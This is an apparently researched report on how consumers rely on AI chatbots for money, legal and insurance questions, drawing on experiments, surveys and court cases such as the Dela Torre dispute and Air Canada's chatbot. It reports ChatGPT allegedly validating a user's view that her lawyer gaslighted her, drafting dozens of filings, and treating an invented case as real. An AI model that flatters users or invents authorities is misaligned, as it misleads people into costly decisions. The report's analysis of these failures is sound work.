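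People often catch errors because something conflicts with what they already know. Someone who asks how a pension withdrawal is taxed usually doesn't know the answer, so they can judge only whether the reply is plausible. In the study that *The Decision to Verify* cites, several participants trusted a chatbot more than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Users who lack knowledge can also give the chatbot wrong information, as some of Takayanagi's participants did when they confused growth stocks (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) with value stocks (companies that look cheap).

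**The cost of checking.** Checking takes time, and most answers turn out to be fine. A rough way to value a check is:

value of checking = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided

Suppose a user believes that one answer in 20 is wrong and that half an hour on official websites would reveal half of the errors. If an error would cost £200, checking is worth £5, and many people would reasonably not bother. If an error would lead to a £17,500 pension tax charge, checking is worth about £440. But a user who has never heard of the charge can't know how much they could lose, and so will tend to check too little when the potential loss is largest.

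*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong AI suggestions only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) notes that people may stop looking for financial information when it takes time to find, even if stopping costs them money.

Customers may trust a chatbot more because it carries the name of their bank or insurer. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a company which promotes its chatbot as reliable invites customers to treat the answers as already checked, and so undermines its own disclaimer. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. The closest evidence comes from Kapadia and colleagues, who found that people rated chatbot-style advice as better in quality and better suited to the person's situation when it carried a false expert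 label than when it had no label. The comparison was exploratory, and an insurer's logo may not have the same effect as the word "expert".

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had made half of Theta's answers wrong without telling the participants. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web themselves.

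| What came with the answer | Gave the chatbot's answer when it was right | Gave the chatbot's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't show how often people miss errors in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched what participants would have guessed. That is why people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when there was no explanation or source.

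Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. They still got most of these questions wrong, although all the sources were real and relevant.

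When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Links may therefore reassure people who never open them. The benefit of sources would probably be smaller with real chatbots, which sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers.

Today's chatbots usually give explanations as well as sources, and in this experiment adding explanations to sources removed most of the protection that sources gave on their own. If people responded to 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, as Kim's participants did, they would accept 77 wrong answers and reject 181 right ones when given both explanations and sources. With sources alone, they would accept nine fewer wrong answers (68) but reject 58 more right ones (239). Removing the explanations would therefore be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more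 than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true of pension transfers but probably isn't true of most budgeting questions.

Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the 12 did. One of these explanations from Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still went along with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. With only three such explanations, the particular questions may account for some of the difference.

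The best kind of explanation may depend on the kind of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested whether people could spot errors in lending decisions made with an algorithm. Some errors came from wrong data about the applicant and others from flaws in how the algorithm used the data. According to the Australian Finance Industry Association's summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data made wrong entries harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The experiment didn't involve chatbots, but it is a good reason to test an explanation on customers before requiring firms to provide it.

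### Admitting uncertainty, highlighting doubt and making people pause

A chatbot could help users decide what to check by saying when it is unsure. In a 2024 experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Kim, working with a different team, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

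This remedy works only if the chatbot expresses less confidence in answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the Indian contract law test, ChatGPT gave high confidence scores to most of its wrong answers, so wording based on those scores would have made the errors more convincing. Better measures of confidence may help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, rather than to the confidence it reports, narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

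Another option is to highlight the words for which the model's uncertainty is highest. Bo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 400 people, described in the same review. They compared highlighting with a permanent disclaimer and with advice that implied the answer without stating it. The experiment used problems from an American law school entrance test and a task of estimating numbers from images. Each remedy made people accept fewer wrong answers in at least some conditions, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on it.

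Designers can also make people pause, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's decision. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions about nutrition with such designs than with explanations alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them. Liu and colleagues also warn that these designs may lead people to reject good advice.

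Having people decide first makes less sense for a tax question, since they may have no idea of the answer. It might be more useful for the chatbot to ask for the person's age, country and income before replying. This would take about as long and would also supply facts whose absence causes many wrong answers. None of these experiments tested it as a remedy.

More specific warnings look promising. In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues found that describing the situations in which an AI system tended to fail helped users catch errors in three kinds of task. For consumers, such a warning might be that the answer depends on which UK nation they live in, or that insurers in different countries ask about different periods of medical history. Personal experience of errors may also help. In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, those who had come across invented citations several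 times reported checking more often (4.2 on a five-point scale) than those who never had (2.8). This may partly be because people who check more also find more invented citations.

The largest improvement came from a chatbot that disagreed with its users. When Ross and colleagues told the chatbot to correct a person's financial misconception, belief in it fell by about 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task. In a separate experiment, the corrections lasted at least ten days. Chatbots that pitched their arguments below the person's level of financial knowledge had much less effect. However, the researchers already knew which beliefs were wrong. A chatbot that is mistaken about a rule could talk someone out of a correct belief in the same way.

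### How real use differs

The experiments may exaggerate how often people accept errors, because people with a real pension at stake have more reason to check than volunteers answering trivia questions. Having money at stake doesn't necessarily make people more careful, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became less willing to admit ignorance after getting AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and there was a reward for accuracy.

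Error rates have the opposite effect. Kim's chatbot was wrong half the time, which might have made participants suspicious, although they never learned which answers were wrong. People whose chatbot is usually right may be less alert.

The planted errors were also unusual. Liu's chatbot defended its mistakes, whereas a real one may correct itself when challenged, or abandon a right answer. More importantly, most of these experiments used false statements, while the most common failing in the Saturn and PensionBee tests was leaving something out. People may find omissions even harder to detect, because an answer that omits a deadline contains no false statement or contradiction to notice.

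Many of the experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or smaller models. Current models make fewer mistakes, and web search gives their users more sources to check, but a better model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a medical experiment with 1,298 people, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, three AI models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. If something similar happens with tax and law, companies will need to improve how their models converse with users, as well as the models themselves.

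### What a disclaimer rule would achieve

A regulator could require every chatbot to warn users that it may be wrong. The best direct evidence on such warnings is a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, cited in a review by Blanchard and colleagues. Medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were about as likely to take its diagnostic advice as those who saw no warning. In another experiment in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source of information reduced people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

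Making the warning more prominent may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a Californian school student, compared disclaimers in different positions on texts about finance, medicine and AI. Position had no significant effect on how much the 52 participants said the disclaimer influenced them. The average rating was 3.4 out of 5 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.1 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings were a poor measure of influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more, a possibility that a larger study should test.

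A general notice also can't show users which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a general notice makes people reject one answer in ten at random. On average, they avoid one error and lose nine good answers. If the chatbot instead flags 20 answers, including seven of the ten wrong ones, someone who checks those 20 could catch seven errors, whereas 20 answers picked at random would include two on average.

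A rule that requires only a general disclaimer would therefore cost little but would probably prevent few losses. It could still help people who don't know that chatbots make mistakes. Regulators shouldn't treat a disclaimer as a substitute for accurate answers, or assume that customers who saw it could have protected themselves.

The case is stronger for requiring links to the official page behind each rate, limit and deadline, and specific warnings about what could change the answer. But writing a detailed design into law would be premature, because the evidence for these measures comes mostly from trivia and other tasks unrelated to household finances. Regulators could instead have banks and insurers test their own chatbots on samples of customers, using answers known to be right and wrong, and report how many of each the customers accept. Both figures are needed because a firm could reduce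 the number of wrong answers accepted by making its customers distrust every answer.

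## Surveys of use, trust and reported losses

Millions of people in the UK and the US ask AI about money and legal problems, and many of them don't know what protection they have if an answer is wrong. Surveys are fairly good evidence of both, but much weaker evidence of how much money people lose, because respondents have to judge for themselves whether the chatbot caused a loss.

### How many people ask about money

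American estimates for 2025 alone range from 7% to 51%. The Financial Health Network, a non-profit, estimated 7% in *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters. The data company JD Power reported 51% in *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that a later JD Power survey found 40%. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports 18% from a Gallup poll. Edward Jones, the investment firm that commissioned the poll, gives its sample and dates in *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026).

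The most detailed British survey is the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which the polling company Yonder carried out online for the Mills Review. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) covers 23 countries.

| Source | Sample and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walster and Waters | US, 2025 | Having used a generative AI chatbot for financial advice | 7% |
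| JD Power | 4,000 US consumers, July 2025 | Using an AI tool "to get financial advice or information" in the past three months | 51% |
| WNYC | 4,000 people in the US, reported August 2026 | Turning to AI in the past three months to help manage their finances | 40% |
| Kemp | 5,075 US adults aged 21 or over, March to April 2026 | Getting financial guidance from AI in the past year, among those who sought any guidance | 18% |
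| FCA | 5,026 UK adults with a bank account, April 2026 | Currently using AI for a personal finance task, among those who do any | 16% |
| EY | More than 18,000 people in 23 countries, published April 2026 | Using AI to support saving and investment decisions in the past six months | 49% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread in these figures. Someone who asked a chatbot what a credit score is has received "information", but might not call it advice. The percentages also have different bases. Gallup's 18% is a share of the three-quarters of Americans who had sought guidance, so it comes to about 14% of all adults. JD Power seems to have asked different questions to get its two figures, so they don't show that use has fallen.

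In the FCA survey, 900 of the 5,026 respondents (18%, or about 10 million UK adults) had used AI for a personal finance task or to choose a financial product. Lloyds Bank estimated that more than 28 million used chatbots for financial guidance in a year, according to Raconteur. The FCA figure is easier to assess because its questions are public, but it could be too low, because people who use AI without realising would probably answer no if asked whether they use it for their finances. The DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 4,000 people for a forum of four UK regulators, found in January 2025 that 35% had knowingly used generative AI and another 40% had used it without realising, mostly through summaries in search results.

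Some headlines have also been misleading because they present results from small subgroups as if they applied to all consumers. Marchant's *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice* (2026) covers a finding about the roughly 5% of respondents who had shopped for or used a pension product, so the "one third" is less than 2% of all respondents.

In the FCA survey, 72% of people who use AI for personal finance tasks use it to explain or summarise something, and 61% also ask it to suggest what they should do, based on information they provide. Asking for such suggestions comes close to asking for regulated advice.

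### How far people trust the answers

The most widely quoted British figure, that 26% of consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, comes from a Yonder question about reliability. Yonder asked how far people felt that tools such as ChatGPT "provide reliable financial information or advice". 1% chose "completely reliable", 25% chose "somewhat reliable", and 36% thought the tools unreliable. "Somewhat reliable" is a defensible answer given how chatbots have done in tests. Among people who had used AI for their finances, 57% considered it at least somewhat reliable.

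In the same survey, 75% of people who use AI for any purpose trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it doesn't know something, and 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information.

Americans seem at least as sceptical. In the Financial Health Network survey, 12% trusted chatbots for financial advice and 43% distrusted them, while 57% trusted financial professionals. Gallup found that 3% had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Young British investors are more trusting. The FCA's July 2026 survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, 47% trusted television and radio, and 46% trusted the press.

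Many people say they check AI advice. Yonder surveyed 630 people who had used AI when choosing a financial product. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion (respondents could choose more than one answer). These answers may overstate how often people check, since most participants in Kim's experiment never opened a source. In the DRCF survey, 21% of AI users had never used any of the listed ways of checking an answer, such as a web search.

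### What people think protects them

Yonder asked people to imagine consulting a general-purpose chatbot about how to invest, then asked what they could do if something went wrong. According to the FCA, the correct answer is that there is no formal route to redress.

| | Correct: no formal route | Don't know | Wrong: a right to complain, the ombudsman, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 40% | 39% | 21% |
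| People who have used AI for their finances | 39% | 20% | 41% |

People who had used AI for their finances were no more likely than everyone else to answer correctly, but they were about twice as likely to answer wrongly, because fewer of them said they didn't know. This is worrying because they are the people most likely to need redress.

The FCA's 24 July survey, run through the research platform Attest, found similar confusion, with 44% wrongly believing that AI-generated financial information is regulated and 32% wrongly expecting compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if AI advice went wrong. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about four points either way.

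Another 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, which doesn't mean they have done so or would. In the same survey, 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to, so at least 24% agreed with both. Some may have meant that AI is enough as long as they check its sources, and others may have agreed with whatever statements they were shown.

Neither survey shows whether people would behave differently if they knew the truth. The FCA has nevertheless asked AI companies for clearer disclaimers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*.

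### The four groups in the Mills Review

The full report of the Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), uses the Yonder survey to sort consumers into four groups. The groups are based on how confident people are in their ability to use AI and whether they trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them.

| | Trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them | Don't trust it to do either |
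|---|---|---|
| Confident using AI | Optimists, 19% | Cautious, 31% |
| Not confident, or don't know | Over-reliant, 7% | Sceptics, 43% |

Mills describes the optimists as frequent users who are comfortable using AI in financial decisions and underestimate the risks. The cautious use it selectively and want to be able to reach a human. The over-reliant have little confidence in their own ability, are relatively trusting of AI output, and are influenced by other people's recommendations. The sceptics use AI little and would need a lot of reassurance to change.

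Yonder sorted people by their attitudes rather than by what they did with wrong answers, so the name "over-reliant" goes beyond what the survey measured. Some people in this group may hardly use AI at all. The optimists could well suffer greater total losses, since there are nearly three times as many of them and they use AI often.

People who trust AI seem more likely to have mistaken beliefs about protection. Among those who use AI at least monthly, 39% of the trusting users thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of the others. But a critical attitude may not prevent harm. The DRCF survey also grouped people by attitude. Among those who had noticed problems with AI output, 17% of "Cautious Adopters" and 16% of the more enthusiastic "Confident Embracers" reported harm.

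### Income and financial stress

People on higher incomes are somewhat more likely to use AI for their finances. Mills reports this for the UK. In the Financial Health Network survey, 9% of upper-income Americans had used a chatbot for financial advice, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else.

Among Americans who had sought guidance, 21% of those Gallup classed as financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled. Age may explain some of this gap, because younger people use AI more. The gap in the use of financial advisers was much larger, with 14% of the stressed group having used one, compared with 60% of the fulfilled. So a stressed person who gets a wrong answer is less likely to have an adviser who could correct it.

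The largest group of AI users JD Power found was people it calls "overextended", who may be a little over budget and have some debt. This could be because many Americans fit that description. In the UK, Yonder asked whether people would use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. Overall, 36% said they would, compared with 37% of people with poor financial literacy, 46% of financially vulnerable people and only 25% of those with household incomes under £15,000.

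The evidence therefore doesn't show that poorer or less knowledgeable people in general rely on AI more. They may still be more likely to suffer harm when it fails. Among people in the DRCF survey who had noticed a problem, 15% of those in lower socio-economic groups reported harm, compared with 11% overall.

### Legal and insurance questions

The best figures on chatbot use for legal questions come from JUSTICE, which surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and in work.

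Only 6% of people who used a chatbot for help with a dispute relied on it alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The survey can't show whether chatbots are replacing some solicitors or whether people with smaller disputes are using chatbots because a solicitor would cost too much.

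Far more people distrust AI legal advice than one might expect from these figures. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,500 UK adults for the Law Society, the solicitors' body, 77% said they did not trust AI to provide it, according to New Law Journal (2025). In a survey of legal professionals covered by Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals*, 77% believed that AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law. Their opinion is informed, but lawyers mostly see people whose problems have persisted, who may not be typical of those who use AI for legal advice.

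Yonder asked about buying insurance policies but apparently not about claims. Reviewing insurance policies was the most popular of the five uses of AI it described. Some 46% of respondents said they would use an AI that did this and made recommendations, compared with 34% for saving and investing. Among people who had used AI when choosing insurance, only 16% for home insurance and 14% for vehicle insurance reported following its suggestion.

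No survey seems to measure how many people ask a chatbot whether their insurer was right to reject a claim. Some indirect evidence comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about insurers and banks. It estimated from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments of complaints, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Some of those responses were well argued, but others took caseworkers a disproportionate amount of time to verify.

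### The claim that 19% lost money

In 2025, Pearl.com published a survey of 2,000 Americans by the polling company Censuswide, in which 19% of respondents reported losing more than $100 by following AI financial advice. According to FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025), Pearl combines AI with a network of 12,000 human experts. The company therefore benefits if people distrust ordinary chatbots. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) repeated the 19% figure in July 2026.

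It isn't clear whom the 19% refers to. The headline of Kessel's *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost...* (2025) makes it a share of people who took AI advice, but the summary below makes it a share of Americans. The difference is large, because the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll: 20% lost money on bad AI financial advice* (2025) reports that only 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI:

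if 19% of all respondents lost money: 19% ÷ 20% = 95% of those who acted on advice

if 19% of those who acted on advice lost money: 20% × 19% = 3.8% of all respondents

A 95% loss rate is hard to believe. The second reading is more plausible, but it doesn't fit all the published results either, since 22% said they used AI for advice on buying stocks, more than the 20% who had supposedly acted on any financial advice. Respondents may have understood the questions differently, or the questions may have covered different periods. The 19% figure is therefore too unreliable to use for estimating national losses.

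Even with a clear base, the question would have limits. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs, respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice and weren't asked how they had lost the money. Someone who bought a sensible fund just before the market fell could report a loss, even though the advice was sound and they might have bought the fund anyway. The survey also misses people who never discover their loss, such as those who don't file an insurance claim that would have been valid.

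Careless answers also distort the estimate more when the event is rare. Suppose 2% of people have had such a loss, and 3% of respondents pick yes or no at random. The survey will then show a rate of about 3.4%, roughly 70% too high.

Self-reported losses show that some people believe AI advice has cost them money, and detailed follow-up questions could help investigators decide which topics to examine first. But these reports can't establish that an answer was wrong, that it caused the loss, or that users as a group are worse off.

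The last of these depends on gains, which Pearl's 19% leaves out. If 100 people act on a chatbot's advice, and 20 lose $500 each while 80 gain $200 each, a fifth of them have lost money but the group is $6,000 better off. A 2025 survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, covered both gains and losses. The Miami Herald reports that, among Americans who had acted on financial advice from generative AI, 80% believed it had improved their finances and 52% said it had led them to make a poor decision or mistake, so at least 32% reported both. The improvements are as subjective as the losses, and Intuit builds AI into its own products, which gives it the opposite commercial interest from Pearl's.

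The DRCF survey has a less obvious commercial bias, but it measured harm of every kind. Of the 2,037 AI users surveyed, 1,433 had noticed some problem with an AI tool, and 11% of those (about 8% of all the users) said it had harmed them or someone else. Their examples included scams, offensive language and students caught using AI in exams, so the share who had lost money through a wrong answer about their finances must be smaller.

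## Court cases and other reports of people who acted on wrong answers

Court records are the best evidence of how individual losses happen. The other side can dispute a claim that a chatbot cost someone money, and a judge may have to decide whether the answer was wrong and what it cost, whereas people answering a survey decide for themselves whether they lost money. But court records cover few people and often omit what the user typed.

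### The Dela Torre dispute

Graciela Dela Torre, who lives in Illinois, had long-term disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), told her story in a complaint against OpenAI, filed in federal court on 4 March 2026. Apart from some court orders, everything in the complaint is the insurer's allegation.

Dela Torre filed a claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in July 2019, and the insurer approved it about a week later. The insurer stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disability. She sued, and they settled on 2 January 2024. The insurer paid her, and she gave up all further claims over the policy. The court then dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning that she could not bring it again.

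A year later, she wrote to her lawyer to say that the settlement might have been based on errors or missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on 7 January 2025 that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that the case could not be reopened.

Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, or manipulated into doubting her own judgement. According to the insurer, ChatGPT answered that the lawyer had gaslighted her by invalidating her feelings, dismissing her perspective and deflecting responsibility. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

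ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a case for reasons such as fraud or new evidence. The motion argued that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had seen some of the terms only later. If the insurer has described the motion accurately, ChatGPT made an error that is especially hard for a layperson to catch. It misapplied a real rule, because the part of Rule 60(b) that it relied on for the first argument covers misconduct by the opposing party.

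The judge refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025, finding that Dela Torre had simply had second thoughts about settling. By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer to it. The complaint lists these filings, all of them allegedly written by ChatGPT or with its help:

| Lawsuit | Type of filing | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First | Motions after the motion to reopen | 21 |
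| First | Subpoena | 1 |
| First | Notices and statements | 8 |
| Second | Motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests | 44 |
| Second | Requests for judicial notice (asking the court to accept a fact without proof) | 14 |

These add up to 88, but one document is in both lists for the second lawsuit, so there were 87 separate filings. Press reports give lower numbers. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* counts only the 30 in the first lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) gives 74, which excludes the requests for judicial notice.

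One filing was a subpoena that gave the insurer five days to hand over records in a case that had been closed for a year. Another demanded proof of injury from the insurer's lawyer, who had asked for extra time after an accident. A third cited a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT responded as if the case were real and summarised it. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about arbitration, so a search for the name alone could have made the false citation look genuine.

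The insurer puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing, and has so far had to pay them itself. Dela Torre lost her lawyers and spent more than a year on litigation, but the complaint gives no figure for her losses.

It is unclear how much of this ChatGPT caused. Dela Torre already wanted to challenge the settlement before the exchange about gaslighting, and she might have tried anyway. The insurer argues that someone with no legal training, who said she had injured hands, could not have produced so many documents without ChatGPT. That is plausible, so ChatGPT is more likely to have caused the number of filings than her decision to challenge the settlement. The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings includes their style, such as a scales-of-justice icon that also appears in its replies.

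An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint had no merit, ABA Journal reports. OpenAI later argued in court that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that she was responsible for the arguments she made, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. On the insurer's account, ChatGPT clearly gave bad advice, but whether OpenAI practised law without a licence is a separate question. A useful reply would have told her that the release was probably binding and suggested seeing a second lawyer if she still had doubts.

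### People who take invented cases to court

Invented citations like Dela Torre's are a common error in court records. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Most such decisions since then have involved people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

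Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main list of these decisions. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Lee (2026) provisionally counts 64 such cases out of 100 in Britain, though his collection includes suspected and disputed cases. He also counts lawyers who represent themselves and companies without a lawyer, so the share of laypeople is somewhat lower.

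Outcomes for people without a lawyer vary widely, as five rulings show. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports the American fines and the Illinois ruling, and *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) reports the other two.

| Ruling | What the person filed | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri appeal court, 2024 | An appeal in a wage dispute, citing invented cases | $10,000 penalty |
| *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, Mississippi, 2025 | Invented cases to support claims against an officer | Federal claims against the officer dismissed, partly as a sanction |
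| *Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority*, England, 2025 | At least 27 cases that the regulator could not find | Appeal struck out, £24,727 in costs |
| Federal court in Michigan, 2025 | Documents containing AI inventions | $2,900 fine |
| *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Illinois, 2026 | Suspected AI inventions | A reminder to be accurate, no sanction |

The Missouri man, Jonathan Karlen, told the court that he hadn't used a chatbot himself but had paid an online consultant to write the brief, for less than 1% of what a lawyer would have charged. Of the 24 cases in the brief, 22 were false. The $10,000 went towards the other side's legal fees. Bandla is an unusual layperson because he used to be a solicitor, and he denied using AI. He said he had found the cases through Google and admitted that he had never read them.

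*Newbern* is the clearest example of invented cases contributing to a lost claim. To sue the officer under federal law, the plaintiff had to show that earlier decisions had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. The invented cases were her main authorities for this. She might have lost anyway, if no real decision supported her, but she was also sanctioned for the invented cases. The judge let her state-law claims continue, partly for the sake of the child involved.

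A British tax case shows how invented decisions can encourage someone to keep contesting a penalty. In 2023 Felicity Harber appealed against a £3,265 penalty for not telling HMRC about a capital gain. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier cases that taxpayers had won by showing they had a reasonable excuse, but all nine were invented. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this, but rejected her excuses and upheld the penalty. She would have owed the £3,265 anyway, so the harm to her was mostly wasted time and false hope. The invented cases also wasted HMRC's and the tribunal's time, at taxpayers' expense.

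Most people in this position don't have to pay anything. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in March 2026 that courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 Americans without lawyers since the second half of 2023. An earlier version of Charlotin's list includes 14 consecutive rulings on self-represented people from May 2025. Seven ended with nothing worse than a warning or a reminder, including one in a dispute with the US tax authority, and in three the judge ordered the person to pay money. Disclosing AI use is not a reliable defence. An Israeli man told the court he had used AI and asked the judge to treat any errors as honest mistakes, but the judge refused and ordered him to pay 500 shekels.

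A lawyer's client has more protection from the same mistake. When a Utah law firm cited an invented case in a 2025 filing, the court ordered its lawyer to refund the client's fees for that filing and pay the other side's costs of responding to it. People who draft their own filings with a chatbot have no lawyer's fees to recover and may have to pay the other side's costs themselves.

Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, and his quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), called it a scandal that AI tools had betrayed so many people who couldn't afford a lawyer. They could both be right, because even rare errors can ruin a person's case.

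The fall is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. The list grew by about 150 cases in the six weeks to late November, but the total for the fourth quarter was only 117. This suggests that some of the additions were older rulings, so the count for recent quarters may still rise. Wrong answers also may not have fallen along with invented cases. In the legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, missing or wrong points were a much more common reason for failure than bad sources, and judges have little reason to suspect AI when they see a misapplied rule.

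### Firms' own chatbots

The best-known ruling on a firm's own chatbot concerns Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that some airlines offer people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But it also linked to a page that said the airline would not apply the reduction after travel.

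Moffatt bought full-price tickets for about C$1,630 and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada refused. Moffatt sent a screenshot, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon. Moffatt turned it down and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

In February 2024, the tribunal found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that the answers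 were accurate. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. The tribunal answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning about websites would apply equally to an insurer's chatbot.

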